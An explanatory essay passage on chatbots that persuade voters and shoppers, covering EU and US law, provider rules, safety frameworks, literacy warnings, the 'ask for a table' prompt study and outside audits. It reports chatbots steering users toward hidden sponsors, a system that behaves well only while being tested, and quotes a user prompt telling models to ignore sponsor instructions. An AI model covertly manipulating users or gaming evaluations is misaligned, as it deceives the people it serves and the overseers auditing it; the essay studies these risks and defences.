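There is still no proof that chatbots win votes. The companies that sell them report how many people replied and how long they talked, which shows interest but not changed votes. Someone who argues with a bot for hours may be the least likely to change sides. A campaign could find out more by leaving a random group of voters off its texting list. It could then compare turnout between the two groups using American states' public records of who voted, and use a survey to compare their choices. But sellers have little reason to pay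 for a test that might show no effect, and campaigns usually shut down after the election, before they could use the result.

### What forecasters expected in 2024

In December 2023 an AI caller named Ashley phoned thousands of Pennsylvania voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress. It could speak more than 20 languages and tailored conversations to each voter's main concerns. Ilya Mouzykantskii, head of Ashley's maker, Civox, expected tens of thousands of calls a day by the end of that year and at least 100,000 soon after. He predicted in Lincoln Daily News' *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI-powered political campaign caller* (2023) that the technology would arrive for the 2024 election "in a very big way".

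Others were more cautious. Swenson reported in *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* that Ashley answered questions about Daniels's positions accurately but gave false information when a conversation went off topic. Daniels's own campaign said nothing could replace live conversations, according to infonews.ca. Colin Delany, who wrote the 2023 article on consultants' doubts, pointed out that many local campaigns struggled even to set up Gmail.

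The cautious forecasts were closer to what happened. Early in 2024, voters in New Hampshire got automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting, and American regulators responded by restricting calls with AI voices. Some campaigns built chatbots that year to answer voters' questions. But when the AAPC surveyed its members the following spring, 44 percent said that AI of any kind had played a minimal role or none in the past year's campaigns, while 52 percent said its role had been moderate or significant. If AI callers had been widespread, members would probably have reported a larger role for AI.

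By March 2026 the share who saw little or no role had fallen to 23 percent, so the enthusiasts may have been wrong mainly about the timing. But the campaign chatbots of 2026 mostly sent texts, not the calls the enthusiasts had expected.

Rogoff had expected politicians to be waiting "with their wallets open". Three years later, campaigns were willing to try the technology, but their traceable spending on it was small. Joe Bonilla, whose strategy firm works for political candidates, predicts that campaigns everywhere will be trying to influence AI answers by 2028. Like Mouzykantskii, he works in a business that stands to gain if campaigns believe him.

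## What law, company rules and user defences prevent

The law covers some kinds of chatbot manipulation better than others. A shopping assistant might recommend the $300 vacuum cleaner without mentioning that the maker paid for the recommendation. A clearly labelled sponsored agent might keep pressing a shopper who has already said no. A candidate's bot might text voters without telling them that it is a machine. The company behind a popular chatbot might quietly instruct it to favour the tram line. The law covers the first case fairly well, because consumer law banned hidden payments long before chatbots existed, but it covers the last much less.

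### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has a rule written specifically against manipulation by AI, Article 5(1)(a). According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains it in non-binding guidelines and divides it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

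1. **Somebody markets, launches or uses an AI system.** This covers both the provider and a business that builds on its model.
2. **The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.** Nobody has to intend this, since a model can learn to manipulate from its training data. An incidental false statement usually doesn't count, but that excuse is weaker if the provider intends the system for elections or health.
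3. **The technique materially distorts behaviour.** It must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
4. **The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.** The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists a fifth condition: a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

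Suppose the shopper would have bought the $180 vacuum if she had known about the payment. The assistant probably meets the first two conditions and arguably the third, but she has lost only $120. The Commission lists the number of people affected as one factor in judging harm, but it also says the effect on each individual must be significant. A loss of $120 each for a million shoppers may therefore not be harmful enough. The Commission's example of financial harm is a chatbot that offers fraudulent products.

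Labelling the pushy sponsored agent doesn't exempt it from the ban, because the ban also protects people who know they are being influenced but can't resist. The ban would still apply only if the harm were significant, and under Recital 29 of the Act, lawful, common commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

The harm condition is poorly suited to politics, because a voter who changes her mind about the tram has suffered no injury and lost no money. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm, and *Regulating the Unseen* (Denemark, 2025) calls "significant harm" ambiguous when applied to disinformation. A provider that quietly favoured the tram would almost certainly not violate the ban.

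A neighbouring rule, Article 5(1)(b), bans exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but not proof that the victim's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The rule fits the scenario in *Just Ask for a Table* where chatbots promoted payday lenders to a user in financial distress. The Commission gives the similar example of an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with ads for predatory financial products.

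The maximum fine under either ban is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's current annual rate, the maximum would be $3.5 billion, more than OpenAI's ads now bring in a year.

### How Rogoff's reading has aged

In October 2023, Rogoff understood the ban in a draft of the Act to cover only secret manipulation that caused psychological or physical harm or exploited vulnerable groups. He thought this threshold was too high. He wanted people to know when an AI was trying to change their minds about a social issue or make them buy something they would regret.

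The European Parliament had the final text broadened to cover manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and to include financial harm. A technique no longer has to be secret to be covered. But the harm now has to be "significant", so both of Rogoff's examples would usually still be legal under this article. His complaint about the threshold therefore holds up well, although his description of the text is out of date.

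He was probably too pessimistic in writing that his first stage, in which a chatbot steers people into revealing more about themselves, would not be clearly illegal in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to process personal data fairly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, European data protection authorities regard manipulative nudging that weakens people's control over their data as a breach of that duty. It is not obvious that this applies to a friendly question in a chat, since good assistants also ask follow-up questions.

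For political manipulation, Rogoff placed most hope in a different part of the Act, which classes systems intended to influence elections as high-risk. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. They also depend on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines by what the provider says in its instructions, documentation and sales material. A company that sells a campaign chatbot would find it hard to deny that it is meant to influence elections, but a provider that secretly tilts a general assistant would leave that purpose out of these materials and so could avoid the duties.

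### Disclosure duties and political advertising in the EU

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) sets out the Act's revised timetable. With the separate regulation on political advertising added, the main dates are:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Regulation on political advertising | 10 October 2025 |
| Chatbots must tell people that they are AI | 2 August 2026 |
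| Generated content must carry a machine-readable mark | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk duties, including for systems meant to influence votes | 2 December 2027 |

The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI applies to any AI system meant to interact directly with them, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Fines for breaking it can reach €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. The duty covers texting bots that pose as humans, whoever sends the first message. It falls on the system's provider, so a European campaign that bought a bot would rely on its supplier to build in the notice.

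Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on these duties, a campaign can't avoid disclosure merely by having a staff member who could step in. But if a person properly reviews each AI draft and then sends it as their own message, the campaign doesn't have to tell voters. Campaigns could do much of their texting this way, but they would lose the speed that makes a chatbot attractive.

According to the guidelines, AI agents must also disclose whom they are acting for. This goes further than disclosing that they are machines, and it comes close to what Rogoff wanted. The Commission's examples are agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things. The requirement seems to cover a sponsored agent that represents a vacuum maker. It less clearly covers a general assistant with a paid preference, because the provider would say that the assistant acts for the user.

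The regulation on political advertising requires ads to carry a label and name their sponsor. Targeting people online with their personal data requires their explicit consent, and the data must come from them. The regulation also bans profiling based on sensitive data such as religion or political opinion. A campaign therefore couldn't lawfully buy a file of voters' beliefs and have its chatbot use it to target them. The definition of political advertising includes messages designed to influence a vote or a law, even when an organisation spreads them by its own means. The regulation might therefore apply to a provider that instructs its chatbot to favour the tram before a referendum, but somebody would first have to discover the instruction.

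### American law

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1914 law against deceptive and unfair practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC's endorsement guides apply this standard to paid recommendations and require clear disclosure of a connection that the audience wouldn't expect. Rogoff reported that the FTC had said it would be illegal for a chatbot to promote a product without revealing the business relationship.

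He also saw that the rule doesn't limit how hard a chatbot may push a product once the company has properly disclosed the deal. This matters because the "Sponsored" label in the Princeton book experiment didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

The FTC's power over unfair practices could in principle cover the agent that presses too hard. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has said since 1980 that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so a loss of $120 to each of a million people might count, even though it may not under the AI Act. The agency would have to show that shoppers couldn't reasonably have avoided the loss by closing the window. It also generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so the threat is weaker than Europe's.

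None of this applies to a campaign, because asking for votes is not commerce. The rules for political bots come mostly from the states:

- **Bot disclosure.** Since 2019 California has banned using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity, when the aim is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Saying that it is a bot is enough to comply. The law defines "online" by public websites and apps, so an ordinary text message may fall outside it. A 2025 law in Maine covers chatbots that could pass for humans, but only in trade.
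- **AI in campaign material.** More than half the states regulate deceptive AI content about elections. These laws mostly concern fake images, audio and video of candidates, and a bot that describes a real voting record in text doesn't produce any.

*Preparing for Generative AI in the 2024 Election*, a 2023 white paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Canes-Wrone and colleagues, urges state election boards to stress that existing laws against deceiving or intimidating voters apply to AI. Deliberately using a bot to give voters the wrong polling date would be illegal in many states, even if the bot disclosed that it was a bot.

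Federal law restricts calls with artificial voices more tightly than texts. Callers need consent before using an artificial voice to call a mobile phone, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that this includes AI voices. Texts need consent only if the sender uses an automatic dialling system, which the Supreme Court in 2021 limited to equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence. Campaigns text people from voter lists, so the rule mostly doesn't apply to them. This may be one reason campaign chatbots mostly text instead of calling.

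Free speech protections limit what more American lawmakers can restrict. They may ban misleading advertisements for products, but courts protect political speech much more strongly, including some false statements and anonymous leaflets. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI election content on free speech grounds. Disclosure rules are more likely than bans to survive a legal challenge. A chatbot provider accused of favouring one side in a campaign could compare itself to a newspaper that endorses a candidate, and cite a 2024 opinion in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts as expression. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech at all.

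The provider's own promises may be easier to enforce. If the provider advertised its chatbot as neutral and then biased its answers, the FTC could argue that it had deceived its customers.

| Case | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed paid recommendation | Illegal under consumer law; AI Act ban only if harm is significant | Illegal as deception |
| Labelled agent that presses hard | Illegal if consumer law treats the pressure as aggressive; AI Act ban only if harm is significant | Legal unless unfair |
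| Texting bot that hides that it is a machine | Illegal since August 2026 | Depends on the state |
| Provider quietly favouring a policy | Perhaps undeclared political advertising | Probably legal, unless it promised neutrality |

European consumer law provides most of the protection in the first two rows. The Commission points out that the law can apply without significant harm, and that even accurate information can break it if presented misleadingly. A chatbot that truthfully praised a vacuum's warranty while hiding that the praise was paid for could therefore break it.

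### Providers' rules and how firmly they hold

Companies' own rules cover some practices that the law does not. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as politics, and it shows no ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. It also promises protection against narrow targeting.

These commitments differ in strength. OpenAI says the independence of ChatGPT's answers and the privacy of conversations "will always remain true". It describes the exclusion of political topics and minors as applying during its test, and says it will expand as safeguards mature. The company could therefore open political conversations to advertisers without breaking its word. Its announcement gives no figures on how many ads its checks reject or how many prohibited ads they miss.

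Rules on campaigning vary between providers. OpenAI's usage policy, as revised in October 2025, prohibits using its models for political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until 2025, when it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. A campaign bot that answers questions honestly might therefore be acceptable to Anthropic but not to OpenAI.

Enforcement has been visible but patchy. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democrat running for president, soon after the press reported on it. A few months earlier, Rogoff had noted that critics found the company lax and that ChatGPT would write a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Trump. Two congressional candidates who paid for OpenAI subscriptions in the 2026 cycle said they had used them for advertising. A provider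 can shut down a famous bot with a candidate's name on it more easily than it can tell a campaign's fundraising email from a charity's.

Usage policies don't stop a campaign from running an open-source model on its own computers. They also bind only customers, so they offer no protection when the provider itself steers users.

### What safety frameworks cover

A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities and deciding what to do if it finds them. OpenAI's first one, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. The April 2025 revision dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would deal with through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. Its studies of 10,101 people, described earlier, are part of the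 research behind such testing.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that the makers of the most powerful models should assess. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign.

These frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes. DeepMind's threshold covers models that someone could use to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. A chatbot that sells vacuum cleaners dishonestly falls far below that threshold, as does one that moves opinion on basic income by a thirtieth of a standard deviation. Tests for dangerous new abilities are also poorly suited to this problem, because the models that outargued champion debaters were ordinary commercial products with a short prompt. The harm to users comes mostly from the sponsor's instructions,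 which the model receives after the test.

### A four-sentence warning

Even if rules don't stop a chatbot from arguing for a hidden sponsor, users may be able to resist it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a short text before a political conversation. It said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side.

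In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model usually argued against the participant's starting position. Across both studies the warning cut the change in opinion by 48 percent, with a plausible range of 37 to 60 percent. Trust in AI generally did not fall detectably.

That is a large reduction for so little text, though the percentage makes it sound larger than it is. In the pooled results, the warning reduced the change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. But the comparison may understate the protection, because the study had no group without a persuasive conversation. Some of the movement may have been people with extreme first answers drifting back towards the middle, which a warning would not prevent.

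Some participants in the second study also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This protected them no better than the general warning did, perhaps because participants could tell the side after a message or two anyway.

The warning appeared immediately before the conversation, and nobody has shown that it would still work a month later or after a hundred viewings. People learn to ignore notices that never change, such as ChatGPT's standing reminder that it can make mistakes. The participants in the eight-week experiment barely noticed that their assistant was steering them, so a reminder would help only if they had it in mind at the time.

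### Resisting the truth as well

A defence that makes people resist every argument would also make them resist good ones. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* shows that this can happen. DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief with ChatGPT, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters hope. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to stay truthful and argue for the view most academic economists hold.

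Some participants first read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's sources. A stronger version added a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party, Trump for Democrats and Nancy Pelosi for Republicans. The stronger version reduced persuasion by 28 percent. It also lowered the share of participants who completely reversed their view to 22 percent, from 34 percent without any message.

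The participants wrote more and argued back harder, even though the chatbot was right by the standard of expert opinion. An accusation of bias seems to make people defend their side, however good the argument against it. Orchinik and Rand's warning names no party and may have less of this effect, but they didn't test whether it also makes people reject accurate corrections.

### Asking for a table

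A more practical option for shoppers is to change the question. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated Wu and colleagues' flight experiment with a sentence added to the user's request.

| Added request | Ten open-source models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
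| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The figures show how often the models recommended the sponsored flight. When the operator's system prompt told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, its rate fell from 45 to 26 percent. The user's sentence asking for a table lowered it to zero.

The table may have helped less than the title suggests, because the most effective request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction did nearly as well alone. Flights with similar schedules are easy to rank by price, but someone choosing a vacuum cleaner may want quiet, low weight or a good filter. A sponsored chatbot could fill in those columns with the same faint praise that it used for rival books in Princeton. It could also leave a competitor out of the table, whereas the tested models had only two flights to list.

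The experiment had no human participants, so it shows only that the sentence works when someone types it. Most shoppers won't think to type it. The paper suggests teaching the habit in schools, and expects price-comparison sites to limit how much a biased assistant can overcharge, as they did with airfares. It acknowledges that neither would do much to help the person in financial distress whom the chatbot steers towards a payday lender.

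### Testing from outside

Users can't see a hidden instruction, but an auditor who asks the same question hundreds of times may detect its effects. An auditor needs roughly 300 answers from each chatbot to distinguish one that recommends the $300 vacuum in 30 percent of its answers from one that does so in 20 percent. If the rates are 22 and 20 percent, the auditor needs about 6,500 from each. Collecting that many with software is affordable, but the auditor also needs a version without the hidden instruction for comparison. Outsiders usually don't have one, and without it, a high rate could simply mean that the vacuum is good.

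*Just Ask for a Table* also shows how easily an audit can go wrong. In one early attempt, the model that graded the answers ran out of space before giving a grade, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent instead of around 65. Even after the researchers fixed such faults, three grading models put the rate for the same thousand answers at 47, 65 and 71 percent. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight much less often than in the original study, probably because OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. An accusation based on one such test would be easy to dispute, so auditors need to publish their code and the answers they collected.

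A chatbot that remembers its users may treat an auditor's new account differently from a shopper's established one. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices describe a system that learns to recognise evaluations and behaves well only while being tested.

Access to the chatbots' instructions would solve much of this. Under the revised AI Act, the EU's AI Office directly supervises systems built on general-purpose models and can demand documents that researchers never see. People can also complain to national authorities, but they have to suspect something first, and the evidence from shoppers suggests that most people won't suspect anything.

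### Publishing what the chatbot is for

Rogoff proposed that providers publish an up-to-date statement of any business goals their chatbots pursue in conversation, and display it prominently before the user starts. His organisation included this in a draft standard for rating AI companies. He expected that companies would find it harder to change their goals secretly, that a chatbot without a statement would attract suspicion, and that the FTC could treat a false statement as deception.

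The strongest argument for having providers state in writing that their chatbots favour no company or policy is that the FTC could then test the claim, and employees who knew it was false would have something definite to report. Without such a promise, American law offers little basis for action against a provider that tilts its answers.

The proposal looks weaker as a direct protection for users. Knowing the chatbot's exact aim gave users no more protection than Orchinik and Rand's general warning did. Rogoff observed that technology companies are skilled at meeting vague disclosure rules with unreadable agreements, and a stated goal such as "helping you discover products you'll love" would be true but useless. A statement of goals could also omit what the chatbot is instructed to leave out, such as privacy complaints about WhatsApp.

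Publishing the system prompt would be more exact. xAI began doing so for Grok after the "white genocide" episode, and Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps. Anyone can then check them for a sentence about vacuum cleaners or trams. A published prompt wouldn't reveal a preference that post-training had put into the model, and outsiders still have to trust that it is the one in use. The shops and campaigns that build on these models have the most to sell, and they would have to publish their prompts too.
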